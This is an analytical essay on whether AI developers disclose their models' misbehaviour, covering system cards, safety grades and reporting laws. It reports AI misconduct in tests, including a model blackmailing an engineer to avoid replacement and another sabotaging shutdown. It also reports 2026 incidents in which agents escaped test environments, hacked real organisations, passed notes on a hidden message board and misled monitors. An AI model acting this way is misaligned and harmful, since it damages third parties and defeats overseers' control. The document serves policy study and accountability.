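In every case in the table, the developer published something after people complained, or at least had reason to complain. The table leaves out any model whose missing card nobody noticed.

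### When the bad news came from the developer

In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 that reported alarming behavior in tests. In one test, the model was placed in a fictional company and given emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences and designed the scenario so that it had to choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone. It frequently threatened to expose the affair. In another test, the model alerted the authorities that someone was using it unethically.

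*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes headlines saying that Anthropic's model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic drew heavy criticism on social media, and some people said the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman, then a reporter at Fortune, praised the openness but thought it likely that other companies would now disclose less to avoid the same backlash. Researchers use the term "general deterrence" for the effect that punishing one firm has on firms that weren't punished. Johnson found that it led to safer conduct at American workplaces near badly run ones, whereas Goldman feared it would make AI companies less open.

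Anthropic, at least, kept publishing after it was criticized. By mid-July it had released another study, in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and other companies also frequently resorted to blackmail in experiments that left them few other options. The study was candid, but it also served Anthropic's interests by shifting attention from one company's model to the whole industry. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still gave Anthropic its highest grade for sharing information.

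Its rivals also published more in the following months. Google published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June, xAI began issuing model cards in August, and OpenAI released its GPT-5 report on launch day. This counts against the simplest version of Goldman's worry, though all three companies were also under pressure over missing documents.

A rival that wanted to avoid headlines like Anthropic's could still publish a system card but leave out the experiment that produced the frightening result, or never run it. Readers wouldn't notice that anything was missing. Days after Anthropic's card appeared, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI may not have known about this behaviour, so the report isn't evidence of concealment. But it shows that outsiders can run some of these experiments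 once a model is public, which makes leaving them out a little riskier.

Some later cards included unflattering findings. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited the Chinese developer Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. SpaceXAI is a less encouraging case. Its April 2026 card treated loss of control as one of the two main risks. The table of contents of its Grok 4.5 card has no such heading, and the nearest equivalent is a final section called "Behaviors", which covers tests of bias, honesty and flattery. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities. The firm had changed a great deal by then, including its owners, so year-old headlines about a rival's model are probably not the main reason for the difference.

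### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year, so its ratings should show whether companies improve after bad marks. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to how much information they share.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
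|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D− |

Of the five companies with a D or D− in winter, three did worse in summer, one stayed the same and only Meta improved.

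Meta's score improved less than its rise from sixth place to fourth suggests. On the institute's scale, a D is worth 1.0 and a D+ is worth 1.3. If the same boundaries applied in winter, Meta's score rose by at most 0.32 and perhaps by only a few hundredths. Meta would have come fourth even with an unchanged score, because the other three companies that had a D in winter all scored below 0.9 in summer. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh reflects a larger change, since its score must have dropped by at least 0.35.

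Even a real improvement might have had other causes. The institute added two indicators to the summer edition, on how companies handle major safety incidents and on military use. Reviewers choose their own weights, so a company's grade can change because the reviewers changed their minds about what matters. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks, and the institute praised Meta for its framework. Answering the institute's questionnaire is also one of the indicators, so a company can improve its grade by responding.

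Unlike Johnson's study of press releases, the index has no comparison group, because it grades the leading companies, which all face similar laws, customers and rivals.

The index also measures conduct and candour together, and only a few of its indicators concern incidents. Meta's grade went up even though the reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee who has signed such an agreement is less likely to tell outsiders about a failure, so a company could rise in the ranking while outsiders heard less from its employees.

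xAI offers an example of how easily one could mistake a coincidence for an effect. The institute complained that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The Grok 4.5 card, dated the same month as the index, contains a section on exactly that. But the company could hardly have planned and run the tests in the days between the two, and it presents the results as a selling point.

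### Punishing admissions

Campaigners disagree about how hard to push AI developers. Tyler Johnston wrote *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* after several months studying large public pressure campaigns, especially those for animal welfare. He was responding to a campaign against responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards developers will add as their models become more dangerous. The campaign's advertisements quoted AI company leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong.

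Johnston approved of these leaders speaking openly and of companies publishing safety policies, even inadequate ones. He argued that if campaigners use such statements against their companies, executives will stop making them, and attention will fall on the companies that admit the risks instead of those that stay quiet. He contrasted this with the group Mercy for Animals, which commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising welfare reforms that fell well short of ending abuse. Popeyes and its competitors could see that progress would earn praise.

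One commenter replied that the public is entitled to be outraged. He or she argued that outsiders are shocked that people who run AI companies think their work could cause a catastrophe and do it anyway, and that campaigners have good reason to tell the public. Another thought there was almost no risk that the leaders would fall silent, because they want to keep control of the debate and somebody else would fill the gap. He asked Johnston for a historical example of too much pressure. Johnston answered that, in his experience, calling cage-free eggs a scam had only strengthened the belief that the reform was meaningless, although the reform nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering. The second commenter then retracted his comment, agreeing that it was better to praise a small improvement, or say nothing, and then push harder.

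Some supporters of a pause in AI development think that critics are far too lenient. They say safety researchers often know people at the leading developers and give the companies the benefit of the doubt. In their view, essays and reports about safety do a company little harm, and it will avoid risky tactics only if it expects serious consequences for getting caught. They can still accept part of Johnston's argument, because pressure that falls mainly on the more open companies may make them less open. Rating bodies could counter this by marking companies down for failing to disclose incidents.

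The cases of missing cards support the harsher critics. Google, OpenAI and xAI each published more within about six weeks of being criticized, while Google and xAI had disclosed little in response to friendly questions from reporters. But pressure worked best on what outsiders could check. It produced a card and then a longer one, but Google's testers weren't identified for five months, and Hendrycks gave no results to support his assurance about xAI's tests.

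Johnston objected to attacks on admissions, and the critics here were attacking silence, so these cases don't contradict him. Only two of them test his claim. Anthropic published more after the blackmail headlines, but it sells itself partly on its safety record and describes its strategy as a "race to the top", so it has more to gain from openness than most developers. xAI kept publishing cards after The Information reported its breach, but California was about to require it to publish safety information. Neither case shows what a company without such reasons to publish would do.

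The index is meant to reward candour and punish silence, since a company that publishes more can earn a better mark for information sharing. Most people never see that mark, though. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summarised the summer edition in one sentence, which said that every company's practices were inadequate and none had scored above a C+.

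## What did AI developers disclose after the agent incidents of July 2026?

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of a series of cases in which AI agents broke out of companies' closed tests. Developers announced some of them, and in others a victim, an outside researcher or a reporter revealed the case before the developer did. Such escapes are harder for outsiders to discover than a missing system card, which anyone can notice on release day.

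### Hugging Face and OpenAI

The first announcement came from a victim, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system. Hugging Face had stopped the attack, told law enforcement and brought in outside specialists. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible.

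Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off some of their usual safeguards to test how well they could hack. The models got out of a test environment that should have had no open connection to the internet, and went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI said in its post that its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when. The think tank IAPS asked in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for policymakers, whether OpenAI had noticed before or after Hugging Face did. OpenAI answered on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reporting that a security alert had started its investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and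 the public the next day.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to recognize the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been working separately were passing each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Parts of OpenAI therefore had evidence of the problem for about seven weeks before anyone who could have announced it understood what it meant.

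OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour, and the two groups published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing its answers. In its first post, OpenAI had described a search for answers. In August it gave an account closer to METR's, writing that most agents already had the answer they needed but believed it wouldn't be enough to pass.

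Of the groups involved, METR most closely resembles the inspectors who counted violations at American workplaces, but it needed OpenAI's permission to get access.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, before anyone had accused it of anything. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The company stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It began notifying the three organisations whose systems its models had entered on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

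The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In each, Claude was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests. The models attacked three real organisations, and in the most serious case extracted several hundred rows from a company's database. Anthropic at first reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the attack.

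In its post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and encouraged other developers to search their own tests. It also listed ways in which its incidents compared well with OpenAI's: it had found them itself, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real, and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

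Anthropic later took back the last of these claims. It published an account of its repairs, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), on 31 August, and a longer assessment in September. It now thought that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that the models had been reckless. It said that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. It had also doubted the newest model's good behaviour enough to rerun parts of that test, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

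The assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks with permission to question employees about confidential matters. A developer that announces three incidents in July and a fourth in September can look as though it hid one, but here the outside review led Anthropic to find the fourth.

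Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was substantial, but it relied on Claude to judge transcripts of Claude. Anthropic also tested some new monitors on the old incidents and found they would have missed the worst one, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the systems it was attacking as simulated.

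On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not name the websites, but the New York Times almost immediately identified one of them as the State Department's. Two sources told the newspaper that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department did not process. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the passage on his blog.

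### Four developers with the same faulty tests

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the same security problems affected all of them. Irregular told Axios that it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, so each developer faced a similar kind of incident at about the same time. This makes their disclosures unusually comparable.

| Developer | What its models did in Irregular's tests | Public by | How it came out |
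|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | 30 July | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI | Entered one real website | 5 August | Its own announcement |
| Meta | Entered one company's systems | 5 August | A news report, then a statement |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies | 18 September | A news report, then a statement |

Meta's case became public through people who spoke to The Information, which also reported that the model had changed the other company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta then confirmed the break-in, calling it similar to earlier cases at other companies and attributing it to Irregular's misconfiguration (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta had launched its first coding agent the day before (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third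 major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). That would have been an awkward week to volunteer the news, but Meta had known for perhaps a week or two at most and might have announced it later.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and that Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story. By then Google had contacted the affected companies but had not told the public.

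Google explained its decision not to tell the public by saying that the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it realised that it was in a real company's systems. It called the episode "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), and a Google vice president said that the model had "acted appropriately". Google's reasons have some merit, since Gemini did less damage than Anthropic's models and the AI Incident Database usually leaves out near-misses in which the system stopped itself. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in. Until it reran the test, Anthropic had also classed its incidents as an operational matter and pointed to a model that stopped. Google's reasons depend on a judgement about its model that outsiders could not check.

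Severity doesn't explain the order in the table either, since Meta's model reportedly altered another company's systems and Google's did not.

The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, disclosed its incident faster than either company. On 4 August it reported that AI agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. This happened in 19 of 122 attempts, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and some by an OpenAI model. Unlike Irregular, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The mistake was still embarrassing because it came in the week after OpenAI's admission.

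SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are missing from these disclosures. Willison's running list of accidental attacks by AI models, which had reached 20 posts by 10 October, covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The other companies may have had no incidents, may not run tests of this kind, may not have searched them for incidents, or may have found something and kept it quiet. Critics could attack Google's silence once they knew what Google had withheld. They have no similar fact about SpaceXAI or DeepSeek, so those companies' silence does them no harm that an outsider can see.

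### Attacks that outsiders traced to OpenAI

OpenAI's July admission did not cover everything its agents had done. In early September, four researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks in the spring exchanging messages on an old German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known "many months before". That is an exaggeration for something that began in May, but it would still mean that OpenAI knew about the messages when it made its July admission.

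A week later three of the same researchers published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). RubyGems is a public library of software packages. Its security team had announced a major attack on 12 May and suspended new sign-ups, but had not said who was behind it. Kitts and colleagues examined the packages the attackers had uploaded, which anyone could download, and concluded that OpenAI's internal agents had uploaded them. They did not know whether the agents had succeeded in stealing users' credentials. OpenAI responded that the agents' tasks had been benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

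That does not explain why RubyGems had heard nothing from OpenAI for four months. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggested that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure to look properly and the second would be concealment. OpenAI might also have known of the attack and judged it too minor to mention. On 28 July it wrote that it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, but acknowledged a few cases in which models had used other people's accounts.

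The RubyGems case shows that a victim can notice an attack at once and still not know which company's agent carried it out. The simple threshold in an earlier section treats noticing the attack and identifying the company as one discovery. Hugging Face was in the same position on 16 July and learned the answer in five days because OpenAI supplied it, while RubyGems waited four months for strangers to work it out.

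OpenAI published six further incidents on 16 September, five days after the RubyGems report. Publicity also prompted potential victims to look for incidents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after the wiki story and confirmed in early October that OpenAI's agents had edited pages, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic. Such searches make old incidents more likely to come out, which makes it riskier for developers to stay silent.

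It is hard to say how much remains undisclosed. On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter about the story, quotes its description of a problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known", and notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Developers had announced only a dozen or so cases. Whether that gap reflects concealment on a huge scale depends on whether the tens of thousands of incidents had already been sorted by severity. Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts came down to four serious incidents, so if the companies' incidents were at the same early stage, most would turn out to be trivial. If they had already been sorted, the public knew about almost none of them.

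### Why some developers came forward

OpenAI's July admission is the easiest to explain without assuming the company was unusually honest. Hugging Face had a detailed log and had involved forensic specialists and the police, so OpenAI could hardly count on staying anonymous, and being caught hiding would have been far worse than admitting an accident. But the RubyGems incident shows that anonymity was possible, at least for a few months, and OpenAI went public one day after making the connection. It may have decided that Hugging Face had to know, and it could not have kept its role secret after that.

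The same explanation does not work for Anthropic's three incidents, because the victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check for incidents of its own. This resembles Johnson's finding that workplaces became safer after a press release about a neighbouring workplace, and it is the best evidence in the sequence that publicity about one developer can make another more candid. It is weaker evidence about shame, because Anthropic learned on 21 July that a test thought to be sealed might not be, which is a good reason to check whether or not anybody is being criticised.

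Irregular privately warned the other developers in late July and fixed its tests, and Google told the affected companies. These steps probably made testing safer, but the public didn't hear about them until reporters found out. The secret grades given to nuclear plants similarly improved conduct but did little to make the industry more open.

Having found the incidents, Anthropic still had to decide whether to publish, and it had several reasons to do so that have nothing to do with shame:

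- It had begun telling the affected organisations on 27 July, whatever the law required of it beyond that. Two of the three victims, Irregular and the operators of a public software library all knew by the time it published.
- People were talking to the press. Meta's incident leaked within a week of Anthropic's announcement, and Google's in September.
- It sells itself on safety, and being the company that searched and confessed suits that image. Its flattering comparison with OpenAI points the same way.
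- It was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the offering on 19 November. A company that hides a serious problem from people buying its shares can expect lawsuits when the problem comes out, though bad news shortly before a sale is also unwelcome.

The reputation and the share sale were unique, or nearly unique, to Anthropic, but Meta and Google also faced the risk of leaks. They had victims who knew, the same contractor, and the same reporters calling their former colleagues, yet neither published first. So the risk of leaks alone can't explain why Anthropic did, unless its executives were better at estimating the odds of a leak.

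The October disclosure is the hardest to attribute to fear of exposure, because it included trivial events that nobody outside the company had noticed. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up as spam. But Anthropic had promised in September to publish regularly on its models' misbehaviour, METR's investigators had access to its transcripts, and government agencies were among those affected. This made it harder for Anthropic to keep small incidents to itself than it would be for a company that had promised nothing.

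The table can also lead readers to overestimate how often secrets come out. Both developers that stayed quiet were exposed, but a fifth company that had kept a similar incident secret would not be listed.

### What happened to those who disclosed

Some of the early reactions were kind. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. Irregular thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency". Hugging Face and Irregular were partners with reasons to be polite, but a developer deciding whether to disclose an incident would have noticed that the victim's chief executive had spoken up for OpenAI.

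The wider reaction was less careful, and many people found the incidents funny. Willison called Anthropic's incident "embarrassing", wrote in August that Gemini needed to catch up on accidental attacks, and announced in September that it had done so on "Felony Bench". Hugging Face put a note to AI agents in a file meant for security researchers, suggesting that the agents get their high score elsewhere. Developers faced jokes and some inaccurate coverage whether or not they had disclosed their incidents. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to explain that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped their test environment.

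Google's silence added to its bad press. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months", and Sabin noted that Google had been one of the few developers that had not yet disclosed a breach. Other companies' disclosures had made Google's silence stand out, as economists' classic argument about disclosure predicts. Still, this amounted to a few days of bad headlines. Meta did not obviously suffer for waiting. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August with concerns about Meta's safeguards, and her letter refers to "Meta's disclosure", although the story had come from unnamed sources.

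Officials treated OpenAI and Anthropic more harshly than Google or Meta, but that doesn't show that admitting an incident brings worse treatment than staying silent, because OpenAI's incident was much the worst. Its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. The Center for AI Safety reports that members of Congress demanded action, and given how serious the incident was, they would have done so even if a journalist had broken the story.

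The complaint from Philadelphia is more telling because the incident was so minor. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A developer can respond to that criticism by monitoring its agents better, but it can also respond by not disclosing false tips that the police have already thrown away as spam, which would have spared Anthropic this complaint.

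OpenAI's report of 26 August shows the same problem on a larger scale. Axios used facts that OpenAI had published itself in a story about missed warning signs. OpenAI had written that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Alabama attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Both companies kept disclosing incidents after this treatment. OpenAI published its six incidents three weeks after the Axios story and the subpoena. Anthropic followed its July post with accounts in August, September and October, each of which included something worse or at least new. Over these three months, the prediction that exposure leads developers to hide their next failure did not come true for the two most exposed companies. But investigators, victims and METR were already going through their records,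 so they had less to gain from hiding than a company that nobody was watching.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's central allegation, that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's own disclosures could help the state show this. Its August report describes the message board in late May, the alarm in June and the outage in July, all of which the company had seen before the attack. In its first post, OpenAI had also said that it deliberately left some protections off during the test. Even if the state's lawyers don't use these passages, other companies' lawyers can see how useful they would be, and McGregor thinks fear of this keeps companies quiet.

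The state might well have obtained the same facts by subpoena, in which case the report did OpenAI little extra harm. But the authorities can only subpoena facts about an incident they already know of. A developer that takes the California case as a warning could still admit an attack within a day of discovering it, since the victim will probably find out, but omit the missed alarms. Readers would not notice the omission unless someone like METR had seen the logs. In early December, less than three weeks after the suit, it was too early to know whether any developer would respond this way.

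## What do the rules on AI incident reporting do about publicity?

A lawyer may advise a developer to leave missed alarms out of a public announcement, but separate rules cover what the developer must tell officials. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on this, and the US federal government has published voluntary guidance. The laws make some documents public and keep others confidential. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, where critics can look for gaps, but to send their incident reports to a state office that keeps them from the public.

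| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 | October 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death, injury or catastrophic damage; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, the environment or basic rights | Significant actions that nobody told an agent to take; near-misses |
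| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Immediately, according to the White House |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office | Standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies |
| What the public gets | A yearly summary without names | A yearly report by the office | Nothing routine | Whatever the developer publishes |
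| Protection for the reporter | Journalists can't request the report, but courts can use it | No safe harbour | Officials must guard trade secrets, but can use the report to investigate | None that binds a court |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, more for repeats | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same definition of a reportable incident as California and New York. It is also the first state law to require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). China has required reports since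 2023, but the rule Wei and Heim describe covers illegal content, not agents that escape their limits.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring serious-incident reporting into federal law, according to RadarFirst, a compliance software company. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would make incidents more likely to be exposed. Liability would make an incident more expensive whether the developer admitted it or was caught, so by itself it might not change whether developers report incidents or hide them.

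### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted

In July 2026 OpenAI may have had no duty under state law to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition of a reportable incident that the three states share. Three of its four categories apply only after actual harm, with thresholds that range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

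The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and a case must meet three conditions at once:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions to finish their test, which could count as deception. They might also just have used every means available, and in July outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
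2. This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were in a test, but it was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition.
3. The deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They consider this the hardest to meet, because an event with little financial loss and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

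OpenAI's August report, published after Arnold and Llerena wrote, described the agents' message board. That description strengthens the case for deception but does little to support the third condition. California officials have since said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI.

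The definition is also circular, because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has risen, until they have the facts that a report is meant to supply. A report that did qualify would need little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions it could leave unanswered, including how long the developer took to notice and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI answered both in August, though the reporting rules didn't require it to, and its answers led to the story about missed warning signs.

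The law is narrow partly by design. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks that was a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

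The EU's rules cover more. The code of practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them, and GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU doesn't require independent investigations or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The federal definition

The federal guidance covers the widest range of events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI. It defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss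 is an event that stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The hospital assistant's deleted appointments would probably fit the first definition, and the faulty update that an engineer caught before it did damage would probably fit the second. California would require a report of either one only if a patient was harmed and the other conditions applied.

The last two of the ten practices, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, are voluntary. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stricter position from the White House. After Anthropic disclosed that its agent had submitted visa applications to a real government website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence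 official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports, and it isn't clear how much of them the public would see.

Immediate reports will often be wrong, as part of Anthropic's July account was. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that the developer has already found the cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first and the details later. The EU code already works roughly this way, with a first report, regular updates and a final report after the developer has resolved the incident.

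### Extra scrutiny for those who volunteer

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Events in the following months partly support this. The Philadelphia police rebuked Anthropic over a false tip that the company had itself disclosed, while developers that published nothing about such small events gave officials nothing to complain about. Google did get bad headlines for its silence, but only after a newspaper had the story.

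A duty that applies to everyone would remove some of this disadvantage. A developer can't look unusually dangerous for filing a report if its rivals must file them too. This may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI had suffered much of the harm from disclosing, and stricter rules would apply to competitors that had not. It may also have wanted to look cooperative while officials were deciding how to respond.

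On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to recommend changes. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked them to consider widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones. The governor's announcement of the results two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), backs broader incident reporting. These are recommendations, so SB 53's original threshold still applies.

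### What a confidential report costs

California doesn't appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a summary each year from January 2027, so the first count should come soon. A low count would be weak evidence about developers' honesty, because even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. The summary will be anonymised, so critics won't be able to use it to name developers.

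The fine for failing to report is small compared with what publicity can cost. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, with $10 billion in annual revenue, has an AI incident, and its shares react as American shares reacted to cyberattacks in the study by Amir, Levi and Livne. Its market value would fall by $720 million if it disclosed the incident and by $3.56 billion if others exposed it.

| Change | Discloses only if the chance of exposure is above |
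|---|---|
| No fine | 20% |
| California's maximum fine, $1 million | 20% |
| The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue ($300 million) | 19% |
| No fine, but a confidential report costs only a quarter as much as a public one | 5% |

The figure of a quarter is invented, and the last row assumes that the report stays confidential. The comparison still suggests that confidentiality could encourage reporting more than the current fines do. Large fines have less effect than their size suggests because a company pays them only if it is caught. They also have a benefit that the table leaves out, since an executive who would risk the company's share price may be less willing to break an explicit law.

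All this matters only for incidents that the developer knows about. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline also depends on what the developer has learned, so neither starts if the developer misses an incident because it never checks its logs.

### Reports as evidence

None of these laws reliably keeps an incident report out of a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law, but not from use in court. Hoefer argues that this legal risk grows as reports improve. The federal guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, find the root cause and write up what happened. A report that records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew helps prevent the next incident, but the same details help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The California suit against OpenAI has made this risk concrete.

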